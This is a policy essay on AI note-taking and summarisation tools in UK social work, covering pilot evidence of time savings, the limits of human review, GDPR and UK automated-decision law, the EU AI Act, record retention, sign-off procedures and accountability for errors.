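The government's claim that AI cut Swindon's administrative time by 63 per cent comes from a 2024 pilot. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), 19 social workers and a leadership support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July that year. Write-up time fell from four hours to an hour and a half, a reduction of 62.5 per cent, which the government may have rounded up. The council said the assessment conversation had been cut to 35 minutes, though the Department of Health and Social Care now puts it at 30.

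People also attribute Swindon's 63 per cent figure to Sandwell and Kingston. However, Sandwell Council's *New technology to help Frontline Staff* announced an eight-week pilot that the council had yet to evaluate. Kingston ran its own pilot of Magic Notes with Beam, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Several councils may have saved similar amounts of time, but anyone who counts the 63 per cent as separate results from Swindon and Sandwell is probably counting one pilot twice.

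The four-hour baseline is also somewhat doubtful. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* reports that write-ups took "up to four hours", which sounds like a maximum, but the council gives four hours as the average. If four hours was the maximum, the typical saving was smaller. Beam also calls the evaluation independent, but *Magic Notes for adult social care*, by Socitm, an association for people who run public-sector technology, attributes it to the council, which used baseline timings and staff surveys. Staff can misjudge how much time they save. The Iriss review cites research in which American police officers believed that AI helped them write reports faster, but measurements showed no gain.

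The council's announcement leaves open whether the hour and a half includes checking. It probably includes some, since writing up from a draft consists largely of reading and correcting it. If it includes none, the saving depends heavily on how carefully people check:

| Checking time, if not already counted | Total write-up time | Saving | Share of the original saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 0% |
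| 2 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes | 2 hours 28 minutes | About 1% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 40% |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours | None | 100% |

An hour is a reasonable time for checking, since playing back a 35-minute conversation at normal speed leaves only 25 minutes to correct the draft. Even with an hour of checking, the social worker would finish 37.5 per cent sooner than before, which is a substantial saving but well below 63 per cent. A council that bases its staffing on the larger figure is in effect assuming the two-minute check.

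Some councils link the tools to staffing, as Worcestershire did when it proposed to cut posts and have AI take on administrative work. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that Dumfries and Galloway had ruled out using its tool to cut costs, but he knew of other areas that had given social workers more cases. Parker argues that employers should protect the time saved so that social workers can use it for checking. This seems the least a council should do if it relies on social workers to catch errors, because a worker given two extra cases has to check drafts in the evening or not at all.

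### Summaries of long case files

A social worker can check the summary of a visit against one recording. To check the summary of a ten-year case file fully, she would have to read the whole file, which the summary was meant to help her avoid. The Canadian agency that worked with Moon and colleagues averaged about 73 notes per family. At two minutes per note, reading those would take nearly two and a half hours, and reading a file of 600 notes would take 20 hours.

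A worker can check a summary faster if the software links each statement to the note it came from. At a minute per link, 30 statements would take half an hour. She would catch invented events and probably most remarks attributed to the wrong parent, but she would not learn about a safeguarding alert from six years ago that the summary left out.

Reading a random sample of the file is a better check for omissions in general, but it is unlikely to find a particular one. If she reads 30 of the 600 notes, she has a 5 per cent chance of opening the one that contains the old alert. A sample might show that the software routinely ignores notes from schools, for example, which would help whoever manages the tool but do little to protect this child.

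She could instead read the documents where serious matters tend to appear, such as court orders, earlier assessments and the minutes of child protection conferences, and search the rest for words like "bruise" and the names of adults who have lived in the home. Reading 15 such documents at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours. She could still miss something that a health visitor mentioned once in an ordinary note, but she would be using what social workers know about files and would get a view of the case that doesn't come from the summary.

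Without the software, a worker who takes over a case on Monday and has a visit on Tuesday won't read 600 notes. She may read the latest assessment and the last few entries, and miss the same alert that a summary might leave out. A summary that includes the alert nine times out of ten would be an improvement if she uses it as a guide to the file and checks the original notes before repeating anything from it in an assessment or court statement. But having a summary may make her less likely to look further.

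### Whether oversight excuses a faulty tool

If reviewers often miss errors, a promise of human review may do harm by making a poor tool acceptable. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also concluded that promising this oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or contentious algorithms and shifts the blame for failures towards frontline staff.

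Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

Green's first claim is too pessimistic about people in general, but fairly persuasive about busy people who check fluent text. The Allegheny call screeners corrected many faulty risk scores, and reviewers removed most of the errors from speech-recognition notes. But the screeners had information from outside the score, and the reviewers were looking for errors that were easy to see. The replies from Biro's doctors and the court report in Victoria are closer to what Green had in mind.

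Another reply to Green is that every way of keeping records has faults, including a tired social worker's own notes, and that imperfect review is better than none. This is true, but it doesn't answer his objection to using review as the reason to accept a tool. A council can keep the review without relying on that reason. It would then have to show that the tool's drafts were good enough for an ordinary, hurried worker to handle, instead of assuming that a careful one would correct their errors.

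Green was writing mainly about algorithms that inform decisions, before AI scribes reached social work, but Parker's account of the scribes fits his argument quite well. Councils short of money are adopting them after light-touch pilots and sometimes pared-down procurement. Social workers take full responsibility for the output, although they can't see a slight gender bias across thousands of summaries or change the model that causes it. Unlike the users of many systems Green criticised, social workers mostly like the tools. Their enthusiasm is evidence that the tools are useful, but weaker evidence that review is working, since 19 of Biro's 20 doctors also found the drafts helpful.

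## What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

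In the early 1980s, Dutch student grant officers pressed a button to confirm each decision the computer proposed. If that counted as human involvement, an agency could avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by paying someone to press the button. The EU's highest court and the UK Parliament have both made this harder, in different ways.

### A credit score that lenders nearly always followed

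The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

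The Court rejected this argument, which suppliers of risk scores could also make to social workers. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was plainly automated. The score significantly affected the woman because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. Since the score played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

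Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it, because it didn't know the method. A parent whose council buys risk scores from a company could easily have the same difficulty getting an explanation.

Not every score counts as a decision under the judgment. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. The same score could therefore count as a decision if lenders nearly always follow it, but only as advice otherwise.

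### What SCHUFA implies for a family's risk score

Suppose a children's service in an EU country buys a model that gives 300 of 1,000 referrals a low score, and social workers close 297 of those without a visit. They weigh the other 700 carefully and often disagree with the score. A low score then leads to closure about as reliably as a poor SCHUFA score led to a refused loan, so a court could well treat the score itself as a decision about those 300 families. An average across all 1,000 referrals would make the social workers look independent, so the service would need to measure agreement separately for each band of scores to detect the problem.

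Agreement with the model doesn't by itself prove that workers relied on it. They might have closed 297 of the same cases without it because the allegations were trivial. The service could show this by having workers record a view before they see the score, as Ofsted's inspectors do before they generate any text.

If the score is a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. Families under investigation have no contract with the service and could hardly consent freely, so the service would need a law that authorises the scoring and provides safeguards. The safeguards the Court listed were sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and discrimination, and a right to human intervention. A recital to the GDPR, which guides its interpretation, adds that such automated decisions should not concern a child.

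It is unclear whether the Court's reasoning applies to a service that builds its own model. The Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties: the person, the agency and the lender. When one public body both calculates the score and acts on it, a family can ask that body to explain both steps, so there is less need to treat the score as a separate decision.

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls the fine the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. Uber has appealed. The regulator found that the decisions were fully automated,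 which makes this an easier case than one in which a social worker reads a score before deciding.

### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it was made after the UK left.

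Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate things about a person, such as their health or behaviour.

The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Parliament evidently saw a difference between being able to reject a decision and taking a real part in it. The Dutch officers had the opportunity to reject decisions, so their decisions would not count as entirely automated under the intelligence services' rule, but they might well count as automated under the rule for councils.

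The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). This description fits social care less well than most fields, because Article 22B still prohibits solely automated significant decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion and sex life. A needs assessment for an older woman, for example, would use such data because it is largely about her health.

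The prohibition has two exceptions. The first requires the person's explicit consent to all the processing behind the decision. Under the second, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the processing must also meet the GDPR's test of substantial public interest. Councils have a separate legal ground for using health data to provide social care, but that ground alone does not satisfy Article 22B.

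When an organisation may make such a decision, Article 22C requires it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. A future minister could use this power to rule on whether signing without reading is enough.

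### The regulator's draft test

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the most detailed official reading of "meaningful". The ICO published this guidance in draft on 31 March 2026. It was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, and plans to base part of it on this guidance.

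Under the draft, a person should review every decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. They should consider the data behind the decision and have enough training to understand the system's limits. Occasional spot-checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A person who only enters data doesn't count as involved either, which would exclude nurses like those in Arkansas. Organisations should record what the reviewer did.

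This is much stricter than asking whose name is on the decision. A manager who signs 40 refusals in ten minutes would probably fail. But the draft doesn't specify how long a review should take or what share of errors reviewers should catch. The doctors in Biro's study, who missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages, would probably have met every criterion. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

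The criteria also do little to help the older woman whose remark about living on toast was missing from the summary. Her manager could meet every criterion without knowing she had said it.

### When a person is properly involved

The Article 22C safeguards stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks for protection in the duty to inquire, an older rule of public law. The rule comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with a plan to replace them, but had not found out whether the council could select pupils fairly if teachers refused to help. Lord Diplock held that the education secretary had not adequately informed himself.

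Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty should extend to whether the system is suitable and reliable. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the decision's key inputs came from or how good they are. The argument applies well to social work, where a council may know a lot about a family but almost nothing about how often its AI scribe leaves things out.

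However, courts applying this standard intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more checking would have been sensible. A council that never tested its scribe would be open to legal challenge, but a modest pilot would probably be enough to meet the standard. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq replies that courts can expect more under the existing standard as reliance on AI grows.

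### The EU AI Act

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the British legal landscape "patchy and confused". The EU Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems by their intended use. It binds a British supplier that sells its product in the EU, but not an English council.

Annex III of the Act includes, among the high-risk uses, systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The recitals mention social services for people who are ill, dependent or old. Software that set someone's home care hours would therefore be high-risk. Software that predicts harm to a child is a less certain case, because Annex III has no entry for child protection, and deciding to investigate a family is not obviously a decision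 about eligibility for a service.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, which include performing a narrow procedural task and preparing for an assessment that someone else will make. The recitals give speech processing, file searches and translation as examples of preparatory tasks. A tool that only transcribes a home visit should easily be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a tool that summarises the visit, because leaving out one remark can change whether a person qualifies for care.

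The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. If the software generates a sentence from the transcript saying that a woman has a low level of need, it is evaluating her health, which fits the GDPR's definition of profiling. The supplier classifies its own product and must document its reasons, so the classification depends largely on whether the supplier describes that sentence as a summary or an evaluation.

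For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires suppliers to design for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are more concrete than most social care guidance. They make good oversight possible but do not guarantee it, since a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong rating.

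The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as some medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on whether a person took part in a decision.

### Accuracy, access and correction

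Most AI-drafted notes aren't decisions, so the rules on automated decisions rarely apply to them. The general data protection rules still apply, whether a person or a program wrote the note.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the UK version is almost identical on this point. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and be able to show that they comply. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The word "misleading" is useful here because a sentence such as "She manages the stairs slowly" could be true and still mislead a manager about what the woman can do.

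People can ask for a copy of their data under Article 15. The right covers the recording and transcript as well as the finished note, if the council or its supplier still holds them. The council normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. It can withhold social work data if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm to someone's health, and it must consider the privacy of other people in the file.

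Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. It also lets them complete data that is incomplete for its purpose, if necessary by adding a statement. This is the closest thing in the law to a remedy for an omission, and the woman could use it to ask the council to add that she has stopped cooking. Opinions are harder to correct. A mother whom a social worker calls "hostile" may not be able to have the word removed, but she can ask for her disagreement to be recorded beside it.

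It may be impossible to prove what someone said once the recording has been deleted. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent denies having expressed suicidal thoughts after the audio is deleted, the court has no recording to check. Lefley also fears that people could falsely dispute an accurate record because nobody could prove them wrong.

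Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but it sets no 30-day limit, so a council can decide that it needs a recording until the time for challenging an assessment has passed. Keeping every recording also has risks, since a leaked recording of a tearful home visit would be worse than a leaked summary. A person who needs a recording for a legal claim can ask the council under Article 18 to keep it, but only if they know it exists and ask before it is deleted.

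### Whether the law requires anyone to authorise a note

These provisions require accuracy and let organisations choose how to achieve it. None contains a general rule that a person must authorise an AI-drafted note before it enters the care record. The regulations for care providers registered with the Care Quality Commission work in much the same way, requiring an "accurate, complete and contemporaneous" record for each person.

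In practice, a council would struggle to defend having no human review. It knows the tools invent and omit things, and the social worker who was at the visit can correct some of those mistakes with little effort. Skipping that check looks like a failure to take a reasonable step. If a future tool were far more accurate, or another kind of check worked better, the same law could allow a council to drop individual review.

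The law can also require more than authorisation. If a council discovered that its social workers were missing two-thirds of serious errors, it could not rely on their signatures alone, because it would know that its main safeguard wasn't working. It might have to change the prompt, keep recordings for longer or stop using the tool for some records.

For court evidence, the law does require a named person to vouch for the text. A social worker's witness statement in English family proceedings must carry a statement of truth, in which the worker confirms that they believe the facts are true. This covers any sentence that came from an AI-drafted visit note years earlier.

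Further rules apply to experts' reports. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments for court?* (2026) describes *Cornwall County Council v M*, a care case about three children. An independent social worker had used Copilot on some of her assessments and told the court she had reviewed them. Later reports still contained the software's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot for transcription, spelling and grammar, but he reasoned that experts' duty to disclose other people's involvement in a report could extend to AI.

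Accuracy alone may not satisfy a court. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a police officer who gave Copilot a victim's interview and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but it was supposed to be the victim's own account. A social worker who had AI write up a child's wishes persuasively could face a similar objection.

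### An AI-drafted needs assessment

An English council uses an AI scribe to draft a Care Act assessment of the woman who has fallen twice. The draft records her level of need as low and omits her remark about toast. The council then refuses her care. The refusal is a significant decision, since the ICO's examples of such decisions include refusing access to a public service.

If the social worker pastes in the draft unread and the manager approves it unread, the refusal is probably a solely automated decision, because neither took a meaningful part in it, even though both put their names to it. It also relies on health data, so Article 22B prohibits it unless an exception applies. The council is unlikely to have prepared for this or set up the Article 22C safeguards, because it believed its staff were making the decisions.

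If both read the draft properly and still miss the omission, the rules on automated decisions no longer apply, but the Care Act still protects her. The council must give her a written record of the assessment and, if it finds that she has needs, of its eligibility decision, with reasons. She may notice that her eating isn't mentioned and ask the council to complete the record and reconsider. The law therefore makes her a second reviewer, but only after the council has done the assessment, and only if she is well enough to read the record.

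In an EU country, the same software would probably count as high-risk from December 2027 because its output includes a level of need. A version that produced only the transcript would probably be exempt.

### A risk-ordered queue

The children's team in the earlier example can read only the 50 highest-ranked of its 60 daily referrals. A social worker decides what to do about those 50, so there is meaningful human involvement unless the worker merely follows the score. The other ten lack that involvement because the ranking determines that they get no human judgement. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes triage systems as determining the type or quality of human judgement that a case requires.

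The ICO's draft defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence what happens next, and the low ranking of those ten fits that description. The council could reasonably argue that they are only waiting for a decision if someone reads them the next morning, but not if they stay at the bottom for three weeks. The ICO also warns that something with little effect on most people can be significant for a child at risk. If someone spot-checks two of the ten, the other eight still have no human involvement.

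The council can't tell from the scores which of the children whose referrals went unread are in danger. In that situation, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone. The council would have to tell families about their ranking and let them contest it, which could alert an abusive parent to a referral. The 2025 Act lets police forces and other law enforcement bodies set aside the equivalent safeguards to protect other people's rights, if a person promptly reconsiders the decision, but Article 22C gives councils no such exemption. Having a social worker read all 60 referrals would be much simpler.

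## What an authorisation should certify, and who answers for it

When a social worker pastes an AI draft into someone's file, the case management system normally stores her name and the time. A person reading the entry a year later could take her name to mean any of four things: she read the text, it matches what happened, the professional analysis in it is hers, or she accepts the consequences if it is wrong. Any of these can be true without the others. A manager who approves an assessment may have read every word and thought hard about eligibility, but he can't vouch for its account of what a woman he has never met said in her home.

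### Four claims behind one name

| What the signature might mean | The check it needs | What current systems usually record |
|---|---|---|
| I have read this | Reading the whole text | Who entered it and when, but not whether they read it |
| It matches what happened | Comparing it with memory, notes, the transcript and, for doubtful points, the audio | The audio and transcript, until someone deletes them, but not whether anyone used them |
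| The professional analysis is mine | Reaching a view independently of the draft, and being able to give reasons for it | Nothing |
| I accept the consequences | Knowing what the tool tends to get wrong, and having the time and authority to reject a draft | The name |

Newcastle City Council's case management log can't show by itself how long a worker had to check an AI draft. The council can audit all access to the case management system, Eclipse, and staff sign in to Magic Notes with a council account. But the two systems aren't connected, so the worker copies the text from one to the other. Eclipse might show that she saved a long assessment at 4.52 pm, but only someone who also had the Magic Notes log could see that the draft wasn't ready until 4.51, which left her about a minute to check it.

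A name on a record is good evidence that somebody accepted responsibility, the only claim they can make without knowing what the text says. The claim about analysis is the hardest to verify. Contributors to Lacey's August 2026 report for the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) described unclear boundaries between what a person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. For example, "She is managing with some support" could be any of the three. Ofsted's writing assistant is a rare exception, because inspectors have to enter their judgement before it produces any text.

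### One assessment, from consent to signature

Councils already publish many of the steps needed to authorise an assessment of the 82-year-old woman who has fallen twice, but some of the most useful steps are only proposals.

#### Asking her

The worker first explains the tool and asks whether the woman minds. North Somerset Council's *Covert/Overt Recording Guidance* (2025) requires explicit consent, as does Cheshire West and Chester Council. Camden Council's legal basis is instead that it needs the data for a task in the public interest, and it gives people a right to object. This makes little difference to the woman at the start of a visit, since in all three places the worker won't use the tool if she says no.

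It matters more if she changes her mind after 20 minutes, having said something about her son that she regrets. North Somerset, Cheshire West and Camden would stop recording but could still use what they had already recorded. Newcastle stops the recording and deletes it, which is closer to what most people would expect. The worker should explain the council's rule before the recording starts.

If the woman had dementia and couldn't understand the question, Cheshire West would allow a recording in her best interests, in line with the Mental Capacity Act 2005. But handwritten notes may be safer. Kingston's evaluation, published by the Local Government Association, found that conversations with little detail or poor audio produced inaccurate transcripts, and identified limitations for people with low verbal skills or mental capacity. These people are also among the least able to challenge a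 mistake.

The woman can make a recording too. North Somerset tells staff that adults may record conversations about their care for private use, openly or covertly, and that staff should encourage them to do it openly. The council deletes its own audio after 30 days, so hers could be the only recording left in a later dispute.

#### Before the worker opens the draft

BASW recommends that workers keep taking notes and watching for non-verbal cues, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. In this case the worker might write "frightened on stairs, living on toast, smell of gas, looks at son before answering".

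The next step is a proposal, adapted from Ofsted's practice. On the day of the visit, before opening the draft, the worker adds a line or two saying which outcomes she thinks the woman can't achieve. This takes a few minutes and gives the council some evidence that the analysis was hers. The procedures published by North Somerset, Cheshire West, Newcastle and Camden don't include this step.

#### Checking it

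The worker who made the visit should do the review. Newcastle requires the practitioner to review the transcript and correct errors and omissions before pasting anything into Eclipse. Lambeth Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice* has the worker copy the summary into the case management system first and then make any edits. If the worker is interrupted between those two steps, the woman's file contains an unchecked summary that an out-of-hours worker could rely on that night. Lambeth's order is safe only if the system holds the text as a draft until someone signs it.

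North Somerset gives staff 14 days to move the transcript into its case management system. That deadline is for filing, and a worker who waited that long to check the summary would remember little of the visit. The end of the next working day would be a better deadline for the check, though this too is a proposal.

The worker also needs to know which source to check against. Her notes are best for finding omissions and things the microphone missed. The transcript is quick to search, but it can be wrong. Newcastle cites Beam's figure of 98 per cent transcription accuracy. If that means 98 per cent of words, an hour of talk at 150 words a minute would contain about 180 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but "can" in place of "can't" would reverse the meaning. A reasonable order is to compare the summary with her notes, search the transcript for anything that seems missing, and play the audio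 only for the passages on which eligibility depends, such as what the woman said about stairs and food.

#### Marking what the software wrote

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests watermarking AI-generated care records, according to CASCAIDr. Lacey's contributors were still asking how a record should show that AI helped draft it but the practitioner made the final judgement.

A single label on the whole document wouldn't answer them. The assessment could have separate parts for what the woman said, what the worker saw and what the worker concluded, with a line under each part that the software drafted: "Drafted by Magic Notes from a recording on 3 March; checked against notes and transcript on 4 March." The date and source would help a later reader much more than the letters "AI". The line would also have to stay with the text in a chronology or court statement, and a worker who copies and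 pastes the text would have to remember to include it.

Readers may distrust a carefully checked note because it is labelled as drafted by software, and once most notes carry such a label, people may stop noticing it. A label that describes how the note was checked is less likely to have either effect, because it gives readers a reason to trust one note more than another.

#### Keeping the versions

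If a letter refusing care arrives six weeks after the visit, the recording the woman could use to challenge it may already be gone, depending on where she lives. Bristol City Council's *Assessment recording summary* states that the recording is deleted once the notes are made, while other councils using Magic Notes keep it for weeks or months.

| Council | When the recording goes | What could remain after six weeks |
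|---|---|---|
| Bristol City Council | Once the notes are made | The final notes |
| Camden Council | After one month | The final record |
| North Somerset Council | After 30 days | The final record, and the transcript in the case management system |
| Cheshire West and Chester Council | After 90 days, or ideally as soon as the worker has pasted the text | The final record, and the recording if the worker left it |
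| Newcastle City Council | Within 120 days | The final record, transcript and recording |

Cheshire West gives a practical reason for early deletion. When someone asks for their data, the council's information governance team has to review every recording and draft it has kept. That is a real burden, but the woman would need those recordings and drafts to show that she mentioned the toast. Although routine deletion is lawful, deleting them to keep them from her once she has asked for a copy is a criminal offence.

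English rules normally allow 12 months for a complaint about adult social care, but keeping audio of every home visit for that long would be intrusive. A compromise would be to keep the audio for three months after the decision, and the transcript, unedited draft and signed version for a year. Ofsted already keeps the draft and edited versions of its inspection text, but doing the same for council assessments is only a proposal.

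#### Her corrections

North Somerset tells the chairs of safeguarding meetings to assure adults that they can challenge minutes they think are factually wrong. The woman should likewise be able to challenge her assessment before the council decides anything. The worker could send her the draft, or read it to her over the phone, and ask "What have we left out?" If the worker asked only whether the draft was right, the woman might agree with every sentence without thinking to mention the toast.

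Her correction should stay in the record in her own words, with a date. If the worker disagrees with it, both accounts should stay. Urgent help shouldn't wait for any of this. The worker can sign, arrange the care and add the corrections afterwards.

#### Signing it

The proposal is to replace the single approval with separate statements by the worker and the manager. The worker would confirm that she was at the visit, has read the whole assessment and judged the level of need herself, and she would name the sources she checked the assessment against. The manager would confirm that the conclusion follows from the evidence and that he accepts the decision on the council's behalf, but he would not vouch for what happened at the visit.

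People can tick four boxes without reading as easily as one. Naming a source is slightly harder to do without thinking, and a false statement about a specific check is more serious than a vague signature. The software could also log how long the draft was open and whether anyone played the audio, but a worker can leave a draft open without reading it, and a manager could misuse the times to discipline people who read quickly. The logs are therefore better for finding teams that are short of time than for judging individuals.

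#### What the manager samples

Newcastle's project team audits regularly, with monthly oversight and a more detailed look each quarter. To find omissions, the auditors have to compare some of the finished notes with the recordings.

The sample also has to be big enough. If 5 per cent of signed assessments still contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance. Listening to 60 conversations of 35 minutes each takes 35 hours, which is too much for one team manager but manageable for a whole council over a quarter. The auditor could then add riskier assessments, such as those signed without edits, conducted with an interpreter or leading to a refusal. A council that deletes each recording as soon as the notes are finished can't run this audit.

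### Where councils don't allow the tools

Councils disagree about whether an assessment like this should involve AI at all. According to CASCAIDr, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that some bar AI transcription from statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding, and keep it for lower-stakes work or meetings between professionals. Others allow or encourage it in statutory work if the person consents and the worker reviews the output. In many places, frontline workers decide for themselves without consistent guidance.

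Cheshire West does almost the reverse. While the technology "is bedding in", staff may use Magic Notes only for assessments, starting with strengths-based and occupational therapy ones. The council may later extend its use to mental capacity and risk assessments. Staff can use Copilot for other meetings, including supervision, but not for "tasks where human judgement is essential". Taken literally, that would exclude much of social work. Islington Council's procedure, added in the same month and largely in the same words, gives general principles and refers staff to local policy or their line manager.

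Mental capacity assessments are the strongest case for a ban on summaries. Under the 2005 Act, the assessor considers whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The evidence is often in how the person answers, such as repeating himself, losing track or replying to a different question. A language model that turns five confused minutes into "he would prefer to stay at home" has removed that evidence and made him sound more capable than he was. It could also make someone sound less capable, by reducing slow but sound reasoning to a remark that he struggled to answer.

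Unlike a summary, a verbatim transcript preserves the questions as well as the answers, so a court could see whether the assessor explained the choice properly. A council could therefore allow transcription but ban summaries in capacity assessments, although the poor transcripts in Kingston suggest that the assessor would have to check the wording against the audio.

A ban on recording also wouldn't cover every way of using the tools. CASCAIDr notes that some workers never record the conversation but dictate or type their notes into the tool afterwards. This avoids recording a distressed person, and the worker has already chosen what matters. But if she forgot the toast when dictating, there is no recording to check her note against.

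### From transcription to inference

SCIE's August findings suggest that the boundary between recording and interpreting has become a bigger practical problem than the boundary between types of meeting. Lacey spoke to four technology suppliers and two sector organisations, and 54 people from councils and the wider sector attended a session on 5 August. He describes the result as an intelligence briefing rather than formal research, and he anonymised it, so it can't show how common any problem is.

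Consent was the most prominent theme. Contributors also thought AI could shape a professional's analysis even when a human "remains technically responsible", and they asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy team. They wanted councils to build review, challenge, amendment and sign-off into practice rather than assume they happen. Some worried that students and newly qualified staff would use AI before learning to analyse a case themselves. If that happened, a signature claiming the analysis as their own would mean little.

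Lacey doesn't identify any tool that acts without supervision. The closest examples in the report are sensors that monitor people at home and "shadow" use, where staff use AI that their employer hasn't provided. Shadow use is harder for an authorisation process to handle because the council has no draft, log or label, and the record looks like any other note with a social worker's name on it.

### Who answers when a signed record is wrong

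BASW tells social workers that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you", and that their liability increases if they use a tool without their employer's permission. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called for guidance with "clear accountability structures" and for "end-to-end accountability". CASCAIDr explains that these structures should extend beyond the individual worker. When the government published its guidance in November, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use", according to the Department of Health and Social Care.

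These positions are less opposed than they sound. BASW also wants employers to provide training and appoint a senior practice lead for AI, and it tells workers that no employer should expect them to use a tool without training and clear guidance. Trowler wants practitioners' judgement to stay central. Much of the apparent dispute comes from using "accountability" to mean three different things: explaining a record, being at fault for an error in it, and paying for the harm.

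The social worker should nearly always have to explain the record, because she was there and her name is on it. Whether she is at fault depends on what she could have done. The council would usually pay any compensation, because English law normally makes employers liable for negligence by staff in the course of their work. The council is also responsible for the personal data in its files. BASW's warning about unapproved tools therefore probably applies more to disciplinary action than to damages.

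The main disagreement is about fault. Suppose the worker had nine visits in two days, spent two minutes on the draft and missed the omission. On a strict reading of BASW's sentence, the error is hers. But the council set her caseload and chose the tool and the template, and it may not know how often either leaves things out. Treating the error as hers gives the council no reason to change the caseload, the tool or the template.

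### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and that this protects the system's reputation.

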